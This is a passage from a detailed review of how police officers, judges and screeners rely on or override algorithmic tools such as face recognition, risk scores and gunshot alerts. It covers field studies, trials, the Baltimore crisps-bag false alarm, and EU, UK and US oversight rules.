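- an eyewitness who had looked through a book of police photographs
- a face recognition program that had analysed the footage

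The program, the eyewitness and the informant were each "75% (probable) sure" of recognising the suspect. Support for the warrant was almost identical with the program and the eyewitness, and about 5% higher with either than with the informant. According to the article's introduction, respondents relied on algorithms more than on eyewitnesses, but the results don't support this.

Overall, about 48% of respondents were likely to issue the warrant and 42% were unlikely to, so many respondents were willing to authorise a search on a single uncertain identification, whether it came from software or a person. The 75% figure made the software's result easier to interpret than the similarity score from a real search.

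A third experiment found less reliance on algorithms. Respondents received a recommendation of only 2 years in prison for a drug offence with a guideline range of 5 to 15 years, then chose a sentence. They stayed closer to the recommendation when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor than when it came from an algorithm or a judge. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people may accept an algorithm's prediction more readily than its judgement about punishment. They also suggest that leniency is more persuasive from a prosecutor, who would normally want a longer sentence.

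### Do people rely on tools they claim to distrust?

Many of Kennedy and colleagues' respondents expressed doubts about algorithms. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors", but then changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Others expressed trust but ignored the advice, including one who wrote "Algorithms are good" and gave the algorithm's estimates no weight.

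These examples show that people's opinions of algorithms can be a poor guide to what they do. They don't show how common the mismatch is, because the researchers don't report a correlation between each respondent's stated trust and use of advice. In the first experiment, respondents wrote slightly more positively about the algorithm's advice than about the judge's or the survey's. The clearest scepticism came at the end, when they commented on the growing use of algorithms in sentencing and bail decisions. A person can oppose this trend and still use a number that an algorithm has already provided without being inconsistent.

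Some people may also fail to recognise the algorithms they use. In interviews before the survey, most legal professionals didn't think of common tools in their work as algorithms or AI. If a police force asks officers whether they trust AI, they could therefore answer about chatbots or films rather than the risk score on their screen. Recording how often officers change a decision after seeing a score would be more informative.

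Kennedy and colleagues found no significant differences between occupations in any of the experiments, so their results don't show that people with police experience rely on algorithms more or less than lawyers do. This is only weak evidence that the two groups rely on them equally, because the about 300 respondents who had worked in law enforcement were divided among three sources of advice, and the survey wasn't limited to people who handle criminal cases. Respondents also weren't asked to do what most police do with these tools, such as deciding whether to investigate a match further.

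The researchers didn't report whether advice made the estimates of reoffending more accurate, so it is unclear whether a respondent who gave the algorithm a weight of 0.2 was ignoring most of a good estimate or a bad one.

### How officers resist tools at work

Officers who use a tool every day have more reason to resent it than survey participants who use it for ten minutes, because they may worry about what it does to their jobs. In fieldwork published in 2021, Brayne and Christin found similar resistance to predictive tools in a large urban police department and a criminal court. Staff feared that the tools would make their skills less valuable and let managers watch them more closely. They responded by deliberately cooperating slowly and half-heartedly, and by obscuring the data that the tools relied on.

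Place-based forecasts can also serve as supervision when car logs record how long officers stay in each forecast box, as in the Los Angeles trial. An officer who resents this could park in the box for the expected time and do paperwork. The log would show perfect compliance even though the officer had ignored the forecast's purpose. An evaluator who relied on patrol logs could overestimate both how much officers trusted the tool and how much policing it produced.

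Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than eliminating it. In the Netherlands, for example, intelligence officers came to choose which predictions managers would see. Counting only how often patrols followed the map would miss these earlier decisions.

Interviews by Veale and colleagues suggest that developers anticipate this resistance. In late 2016 the researchers spoke to 27 people who built or managed machine learning systems for public bodies in five countries, not including the United States. The interviewees worked on tax, prisons and child protection as well as policing. They mostly described how other people used their systems, so their accounts are second-hand.

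One interviewee, who led a forecasting project for the police in a large city, had designed the interface to let officers choose among the highest-risk places. An officer who thought the third-ranked place had the highest risk could go there. The developer hoped officers would be more willing to use a system that gave them options rather than orders. Offering a choice may well increase use, but it also makes it easy for officers to pick whichever prediction matches their existing view.

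A modeller in a justice ministry said that staff who combined the model with professional judgement might use its output only when it "aligns with the intuition of the user". If they always did this, the model would never change a decision. It would only make staff more confident and give them something official to cite.

Officers may also see little reason to use a tool whose predictions match their own views, even if they trust those predictions. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues that users were often disappointed with the crime maps because they looked like the ones analysts already drew. The modeller thought these users were missing the point, since the software saved several days of work.

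How people like to work also affects whether they follow a tool's instructions. The former head of a national predictive policing programme said that helicopter pilots disliked software that told them which way to fly, because they were used to deciding for themselves. Motorcycle police were happy to go from one high-risk area to the next, because they had joined the police to catch offenders. Both groups were presumably experienced, so a difference in knowledge doesn't easily explain why they reacted differently.

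An organisation's rules also affect how officers use these tools. Selten and colleagues describe research by Albert Meijer and others on similar prediction systems in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch officers treated the system as a "helping hand", while German officers had less freedom to depart from its recommendations. An observer could easily mistake the effect of these rules for a difference in how much officers trust the system.

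### Do these findings conflict?

The findings on automation bias conflict less than they appear to, because researchers have used the term for different things. Selten and colleagues compared advice that agreed with people's own judgement with advice that contradicted it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people followed an algorithm more than a human expert. People who defer heavily to both would show no bias on this second test, even though they would accept almost any mistake the software made. Howard and colleagues found that face-match labels from a computer and from a person swayed volunteers equally, so the source may matter less than receiving an answer at all.

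The results may differ because officers resist advice when they have a view of their own and accept it when they have none. A patrol officer may know a district well, but nobody knows in advance whether a stranger's face belongs to a particular suspect. This would help explain why the Dutch officers trusted contrary advice less, while Kennedy and colleagues' respondents, who never saw the footage or the suspect, treated the program's match like an eyewitness identification. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people who were guessing were much more likely than people who felt certain to adopt the system's wrong answer.

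Officers might accept a tool's wrong answer when they have no view of their own or when it matches what they already think, and challenge it only when it contradicts something they feel sure of. This would fit the West Midlands case, in which a chatbot's false answer supported what the force already believed about visiting fans.

This inference draws on studies of different people doing different tasks, and some evidence counts against it. In the Dutch experiment, contrary advice changed decisions in the stabbing scenario, where officers nearly all preferred the same place. It had no significant effect in the burglary scenario, where they had no shared preference and should have been easiest to influence. However, with only about 24 officers in each group, a test would miss a shift from 50% to 75% about half the time, so the burglary result is weak evidence against the inference.

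Other possible explanations do not depend on whether the officer has a view. Officers may defer to face recognition because they believe computers are good at it, or because checking a match takes effort. Spanish officers may appear to accept VioGén's scores because the rules let them raise a risk level but not lower it.

To test whether officers defer more to a tool when they know less about a district, researchers could randomly give half of them a detailed briefing on the district and the other half only a map. Each officer would decide where to send a patrol and rate their confidence before seeing the tool's advice. The researchers would use past cases with known outcomes, including some in which the tool was wrong. If officers do defer more when they know less, those with only a map should switch to the tool's answer more often, including when it is wrong.

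Such an experiment would need to be larger than the Dutch one. Suppose 30% of officers without a briefing switch to a wrong answer, compared with 20% of those with one. The researchers would need about 290 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. They would also need to repeat the test with face matches, for instance by letting some officers study several photographs of the suspect beforehand. If knowledge made officers resist wrong forecasts but not wrong matches, the difference would probably be due to how they regard the two kinds of tool.

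## Does keeping a human in the loop change outcomes?

Pairing a person with a tool usually changes some decisions, but there is little evidence that it improves what happens to people. In experiments, people with a tool tend to do better than people alone, but worse than the tool alone when the tool was already better than they were. In the most rigorous courtroom trial, a risk score did not make a judge's decisions detectably more accurate. Human reviewers stop many false police alerts, but a correct review doesn't always prevent harm. In Baltimore County, officials cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes, but armed police still came.

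### Why override rates can't answer the question

To find out whether a human check helps, an evaluator needs to compare analysts who use the tool with the tool alone. Comparing those analysts with others who don't have the tool shows whether the tool helps. Both comparisons should look at what happened to people, such as how many innocent people police stopped and how many victims they failed to protect.

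Override rates are easier to collect but don't show any of this. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right, and a reviewer overrides 100 of them. If those are the 100 wrong ones, no errors remain. If they are all right ones, there are now 200 errors. The override rate is 10% in both cases. In general, if the tool makes *E* errors, the reviewer makes *O* overrides and a share *q* of the overrides correct an error, the number of errors afterwards is:

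*E* + *O*(1 − 2*q*)

Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. If a tool is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who overrode 100 of its recommendations at random would correct about 10 errors and introduce about 90. The more accurate the tool, the better the reviewer has to be at finding its mistakes.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad. A police force might accept many mistaken overrides if their only effect is to add protection, as when Spanish officers raise a VioGén risk score.

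### Call screeners who caught a computer fault

The strongest evidence for human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records on the family's past contact with welfare, justice and health services. If the estimated risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

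The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so screeners had seen some incorrect scores. The error created a natural experiment that no researcher could ethically have set up, because it involved showing false scores to people handling real reports of abuse. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked how screeners had responded to the wrong ones.

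Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labeled "mandatory", but only 57% of those given the label by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and offered services to more than half of those who should have scored higher but only 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had chosen well.

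The screeners took some account of the software. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the "mandatory" label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to policing. Screeners still investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken "mandatory" label, and below the highest scores they rarely corrected a score that was too high, which in policing is the error most likely to lead to an unjustified stop. The screeners had also heard the call, could look up the correct records and had learned the job before the software existed. A constable with a risk score may have none of these advantages, and if the record itself is false, looking it up will only confirm the mistake.

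The study also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the software should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to a child's safety, and the study doesn't show how often screeners noticed such scores. The fault also removed parts of some families' histories rather than changing scores at random, and a screener might easily have learned about a long history from the call.

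### When does a person make the tool worse?

Results from experiments on other tasks are less favourable. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table shows how much better or worse the combination did, in standard deviations.

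| Combination compared with | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People alone, where they were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
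| AI alone, where it was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One team used the same experimental design for two different tasks, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

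If this holds for police work, reviewers are most likely to help where they already outperform the tool, perhaps in judging whether a burglary pattern is real. They are less likely to help in comparing two clear photographs. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people using an accurate aid did worse than the aid alone. But results varied widely between experiments, so the average is weak evidence about any particular tool.

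Experiments on criminal justice risk scores, reviewed in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), fit the general pattern. Ben Green and Yiling Chen, for example, asked members of the public to predict defendants' behaviour. Participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but still significantly less accurately than the score alone. The score also affected predictions differently for black and white high-risk defendants.

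In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 people, Green and Chen found that seeing a risk score led participants to give risk more weight in their decisions, relative to other considerations such as the harm of detention. A tool can therefore change a person's decision without changing their estimate of the risk.

### Which overrides are mistakes?

The best evidence on overrides outside the laboratory comes from judges, and it suggests that only a few people override well. In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 US bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better.

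The more successful and less successful judges seem to have used different information. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved violence or aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misconduct. An average override rate for the whole court would not have shown this difference.

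Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia, where a risk score was supposed to help divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges tended to treat young defendants more leniently than the score implied. This may have been deliberate, because youth raises the risk of reoffending but many people think it also makes an offender less blameworthy. Judges also gave black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which is much harder to justify.

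In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, following every recommendation would have meant fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending. Whether the overrides improved outcomes therefore depends partly on how much extra crime one would accept to keep someone out of prison. The score's influence also faded over time, which is evidence against the idea that people inevitably come to defer to a tool.

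### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes closest to the comparison needed here. A judge decided whether arrested people could be released on a signature alone or had to post cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge received a Public Safety Assessment score, which is based on age and criminal history, and a recommendation derived from it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

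| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the tool in three-quarters of cases after seeing its score, but would have agreed in 70% without it, so the agreement rate overstates how often the judge followed the tool. The score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points and left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged.

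Judging whether the decisions were correct is harder. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody can see what the arrestee would have done after an unconditional release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects police forecasts too.

Randomisation helps because the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. Suppose 140 people released on a signature offend in the group without the score, and 120 in an equally large group with it (invented figures). The judge with the score must then have required cash bail from about 20 more of the would-be offenders. An evaluator can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of would-be offenders.

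Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy with and without the score, whether the outcome was missing court, a new offence or a new violent offence. Following the tool automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge. For violent offences, they preferred the judge alone even if an unnecessary bail order was only 35% as bad as missing an offender. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

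This is good evidence that a human can decide better than a tool, but it comes from one court and one fairly simple tool. In a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others, a more advanced algorithm could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. But nobody had tested that algorithm on real defendants.

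### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A score can affect people's lives more when it comes with a policy on how to use it. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied Travis County, Texas, before and after it adopted risk scores for bail. After the change, fewer people stayed in jail before trial, and more were released without paying money. The study found no increase in violent offending before trial, but some sign of a small increase in non-violent offending. Because the county didn't randomise the change, the study is weaker evidence than the Wisconsin trial on whether the scores caused these outcomes. It also can't fully separate the effect of seeing a score from the effect of a policy favouring release.

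Medicine has more trials than policing because doctors can often find out later who was ill. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, whereas standard screening used two for every scan. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. The trial showed that screening with AI was no worse than standard screening and required 44% fewer readings. A human check can therefore work well when people concentrate on the riskiest cases, but police seldom get such clear confirmation of whether a judgment was right.

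Long use of a tool may also change how well people perform without it. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics looked at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. Patients may have differed between the two periods, so the drop doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. But a police trial lasting a few weeks would miss any such decline, and an analyst who has always worked with a tool may not be able to do what the Allegheny screeners did. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes ways to design trials for people who see a tool's advice repeatedly.

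### How well do officers check live facial recognition alerts?

In early police trials of live facial recognition, many alerts were wrong and officers had only seconds to check them. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six Metropolitan Police deployments in London and published their findings in 2019. Of the 42 alerts they could assess, police verified eight (19%) as correct. Officers stopped 22 people, 14 of whom were not the person on the watchlist.

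The human check helped, since 36% of stops involved the right person, compared with 19% of alerts. But most of the people stopped had still been misidentified. Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of intervening, and some officers stopped people before the control room had reached a decision.

The software now makes far fewer mistakes. The force reported that its deployments in the year to September 2025 produced 2,077 alerts from about 3.1 million faces, and that ten were false. It made 962 arrests after these deployments and said that none resulted from a false alert.

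The force often gives the false alert rate as 0.0003% of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate was about 0.5%, which is still very low but more than a thousand times higher. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is worrying, but ten cases are too few to measure a racial difference reliably.

Better software and stricter settings probably explain most of the improvement since 2019. They also leave officers much less to correct, because about 199 in 200 alerts are now right. Mistakes can still take time to resolve. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the software misidentified near London Bridge in February 2024, told the BBC that officers held him for about 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints. He said they let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport.

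### Gunshot alerts that had already passed a review

Reviewers of gunshot alerts have much less information to work with. After the software in ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's gunshot detection system, classifies a recording, a reviewer at the company listens to it, looks at its waveform and usually decides within a minute whether to alert the police. A person has therefore already approved the alerts that officers receive.

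Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 such alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9%. Leaving out alerts with no recorded outcome raises this to only about 11%. In New York, the city comptroller found that police confirmed a shooting after 13% of alerts in June 2023.

These figures mean that police often can't confirm an alert even after a reviewer has approved it. Officers may find no trace of a real shooting, so it doesn't follow that about 90% of the alerts were false. In Chicago, the inspector general also found that some officers cited the number of past alerts in an area when justifying a stop or search. Unconfirmed alerts could therefore affect people who were nowhere near the original noise.

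The Associated Press reported in 2023 that, according to the company, reviewers reversed the software's classification about 10% of the time. This shows that reviewers don't approve everything automatically, but not whether their reversals were right, which can never be determined for many of them.

### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with three friends after football practice. Omnilert software that searches school camera footage for guns flagged him as possibly armed, but he was holding a bag of crisps. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the students.

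Safety staff had cancelled the alert well before then. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline, and IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* adds the dispatch time from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review and cancel it |
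| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Dispatchers send officers, according to the lawsuit |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

The safety department cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* wrongly says that the department cancelled it after officers had searched a student and found no weapon.

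Omnilert's staff made the first human mistake. The company told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that its staff verified it before sending it to the schools (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). According to the lawsuit, the alert had a 90% confidence rating. The three local reviewers saw the same image and rejected it.

School officials say the principal then reported the original alert without knowing it had been cancelled. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened a link in a text message and enlarged the image, and that anyone doing this on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The students' lawyer, however, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

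The police could also have caught the mistake. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for them, and one of the officials who cancelled it was a police sergeant. But the officers who went to the school were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. According to the lawsuit, they had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

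Evidence from the same school system also strongly supports human review. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* describes the rest as false positives. If police had responded to every alert, they would have made thousands of unnecessary visits to schools, some with guns drawn.

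Human review can't help when the software sends no alert. A Baltimore councilman pointed out that the same system had failed to detect a hidden gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025.

### Four ways a human check fails

A human check can fail even if the reviewer is good at spotting errors, as the Baltimore case shows.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The reviewer accepts the error | Omnilert's staff approved the picture of Allen |
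| The reviewer lacks the information or time to find it | A gunshot reviewer has a short recording and about a minute |
| Someone acts without waiting for the review | London officers stopped people before the control room had decided |
| The reviewer is right but the acting officer doesn't heed the decision | Police went to Kenwood High School after the cancellation |

Records may not show whether a reviewer approved a false alert because they misread the recording or because it lacked the necessary information. A more skilled reviewer might have recognised the bag of crisps, but skill can't recover information that a recording doesn't contain. In Baltimore, the correct answer already existed but didn't reach the officers in time, so they acted without the review rather than ignoring it.

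These failures add up. Let *r* be the chance that someone reviews a false alert before police act, *d* the chance that the reviewer recognises it as false, and *h* the chance that the acting officer heeds the decision. The share of false alerts that the check stops is:

*r* × *d* × *h*

Suppose *r* and *h* are both 95% and *d* is 90% (invented figures). The check then stops about 81% of false alerts. A reviewer who never made a mistake would raise this only to about 90%, because about one false alert in ten would still get past the other two steps. Most laboratory experiments measure only *d*, since the participant always sees the case and always makes the final decision.

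## Which rules and working methods make the human check effective?

Most laws on police tools require a person to review the output and let that person reject it. Very few require anyone to show that the reviewer can recognise an error. Rules that make police find independent evidence before an arrest look more promising, though nobody has measured how many wrongful arrests they prevent. Good evidence from fingerprint work supports some working methods, such as blind second review, but police have hardly tested them on face searches or forecasts.

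### What EU law asks of the reviewer

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned software that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. A detective who has found a man's fingerprint at a burglary could therefore use software to help assess whether the man was involved.

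The word "solely" describes what the prediction is based on, not who makes the final decision, so adding a reviewer doesn't make a banned score lawful. The ban covers only predictions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary burglary map.

The Act allows other person-based scores but classes them as high-risk, along with face searches. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the supplier must make it possible for the people overseeing a system to:

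- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

These duties concern what the reviewer is able to do and set no standard for how often the reviewer must be right. A police force could meet them even if its reviewers were as inaccurate as the passport staff in White and colleagues' experiment.

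Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception therefore covers the users whose mistakes are most likely to end in an arrest. It is also unclear whether "separately" means that the second person must not know the first one's verdict. According to a recital in the Act, it could be enough for the system to log both verifications.

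Article 26 is more useful against wrongful arrests. It bars police from relying solely on the output of a retrospective face search when they make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. Countries can waive the two-person check but not this rule.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These police tools fall under the earlier date. The wording of Article 14 did not change.

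### UK and US rules

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions by police. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement is meaningful, a force must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

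A significant decision that uses sensitive data, such as a face template, can't be solely automated unless the person explicitly consents or a law requires or authorises it. For other significant automated decisions, the force must normally tell the person about the decision and let them contest it with a human. The force can withhold these safeguards to protect an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable.

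These rules mainly determine which decisions need extra protection. If an officer properly considers a face match before an arrest, the decision to arrest isn't solely automated, so the extra protection doesn't apply. The Act doesn't specify how long the officer must look or what else they must check.

Under the 2024 settlement between Detroit and Robert Williams, Detroit police can no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Because a witness can easily pick out a lookalike, police also can't put a suspect from a face search in a line-up unless they already have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers, paid Williams $300,000 and promised to review every case since 2017 in which police had used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the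 agreement for four years.

Some US states have similar but less detailed laws. In Washington and Maryland, a match can't be the only basis for probable cause. This "sole basis" rule is weaker than it sounds, because police can satisfy it with a line-up or a detective's opinion that the faces look alike. Fargo police could have said they had more than the match when they arrested Angela Lipps.

Virginia goes further and bars police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application. This stops a judge from giving the match too much weight, but it could also hide how police found the suspect, which the judge needs to know. A judge who reads only that a witness picked the suspect from a line-up can't tell that software had chosen the suspect for looking like the offender.

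Two states also regulate police reports written with AI. Utah requires a disclaimer and a statement that the officer has checked the report for accuracy. California requires a label and a signature confirming that the officer has reviewed the contents. Police there must also keep the first draft and a record of who used the software and which recording it worked from. A signature shows who is responsible for any remaining error.

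### Do oversight rules ask for something people can't do?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that these policies rest on a false assumption. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that a person must have discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

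An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Giving people discretion to override the tool doesn't solve the problem either, in Green's view, because most research finds that they override algorithms badly. Under policies that require meaningful human input, reviewers must be free to disagree with the tool, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. But freedom to disagree leads to bad overrides, explanations often don't help, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

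Green thinks checking a tool's predictions is inherently difficult. Agencies usually buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. The policies that require human checks also contradict themselves. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If a score can't change any sentences, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy remain.

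Green's second objection is that the rules shield weak tools from blame. An agency can tell the public that a reviewer will catch any errors, then blame the reviewer when one gets through. After Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation." Green points out that the same chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated better, but the chief and the vendors had decided that detectives should receive these matches.

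Green would move the main check to before an agency adopts a tool. The agency would have to explain in writing why the tool suits the decision, and provide evidence that people make better decisions with it and that the proposed human check works. It could use the tool only after the public had reviewed this case and a democratic process had approved its use. Green doesn't think this would be enough for police face recognition, which he wants banned.

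The best reply is that approving a tool can't settle an individual case. A council might be right that a face search is useful on average, but someone still has to find out whether Lipps was in North Dakota. Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments in which people had little or no information that the algorithm lacked. Investigators, however, can get bank records, and the Allegheny call screeners could look up a family's file. In the Wisconsin bail trial, published after Green's article, the judge alone did better than the tool alone would have done.

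This reply supports some human checks, but it gives little support to a second look at the same two photographs. It also leaves the objection about blame largely unanswered, since even a good reviewer can become an excuse for buying a bad tool. Green accepts that human oversight will probably improve somewhat, so the two sides disagree less in practice than it first appears. A police force could keep the reviewer but still be required to prove that the review works.

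In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues propose that human operators in UK policing remain the ultimate decision-makers. But an independent regulator would have to authorise high-risk uses in advance, and police could use only certified technology for them. Using a regulated tool outside these rules would be a criminal offence. A check before purchase might help, because the team's interviews with police revealed a worrying susceptibility to vendors who repackage basic tools, such as ordinary language models, as bespoke products without explaining how they work.

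### Which working methods have evidence behind them?

| Method | Error it targets | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the output | Adopting the tool's answer | Members of the public, on other tasks |
| Hide rank and score | Favouring the top candidate | Fingerprint examiners during casework |
| Blind second review | Following a colleague's verdict | Fingerprint examiners in a study |
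| Independent evidence before action | Arresting a lookalike | Past police cases, but no trial |
| Trace each claim to a source | Repeating a false statement | Fact-checkers, historians and students |
| Insert known errors | Missing mistakes without anyone noticing | A forensic laboratory that serves Houston's police |
| Log overrides with outcomes | Overriding correct outputs | Court and child-welfare records |

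### Stopping the output from steering the reviewer

Before opening the forecast, an analyst can record which streets they would patrol, which makes it harder to adopt the software's answer without noticing. Green cites experiments in which asking for a preliminary decision improved how people used algorithms. In one of them, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with the help of a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were given ordinary explanations. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, so busy officers might look for ways around them.

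In a face search, the operator can't judge a match before seeing a candidate, but they can first write down distinctive features of the face in the probe image, such as a scar or the shape of an ear. Otherwise the candidate's face may influence what they think they see in a blurred image. When Bradford Ulery and colleagues asked 170 fingerprint examiners to mark the details of a crime-scene print before and during its comparison with a suspect's print, the examiners added or removed details in 90% of the cases in which they declared a match. Some changes were probably improvements, but a written first version lets someone else check them.

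Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the software's answer can still adopt its errors. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants gave their own answer first, but those who had guessed still often switched to the software's wrong answer. Nobody has published a trial of this method with police who use forecasts or face searches.

A force can shuffle the candidate list and remove the scores so that the reviewer doesn't know which face the software ranked highest. The best evidence that order matters comes from a 2012 study by Itiel Dror and colleagues. They added 3,680 candidate lists to the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the matching print. The examiners were more likely to wrongly declare a match with a print near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. How often they missed a true match also depended on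 its position.

This shows the bias clearly, but it doesn't show how many errors a shuffled list would prevent. Hiding the score also removes useful information, because a higher score usually means a match is more likely. One solution is to show the score after the reviewer has decided. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that averaging the independent ratings of a trained face examiner and a leading algorithm gave better results than averaging those of two examiners. The test used only 20 pairs of faces, and the pairs did not come from a search of a large database, which could turn up lookalikes that are harder for both the examiner and the algorithm.

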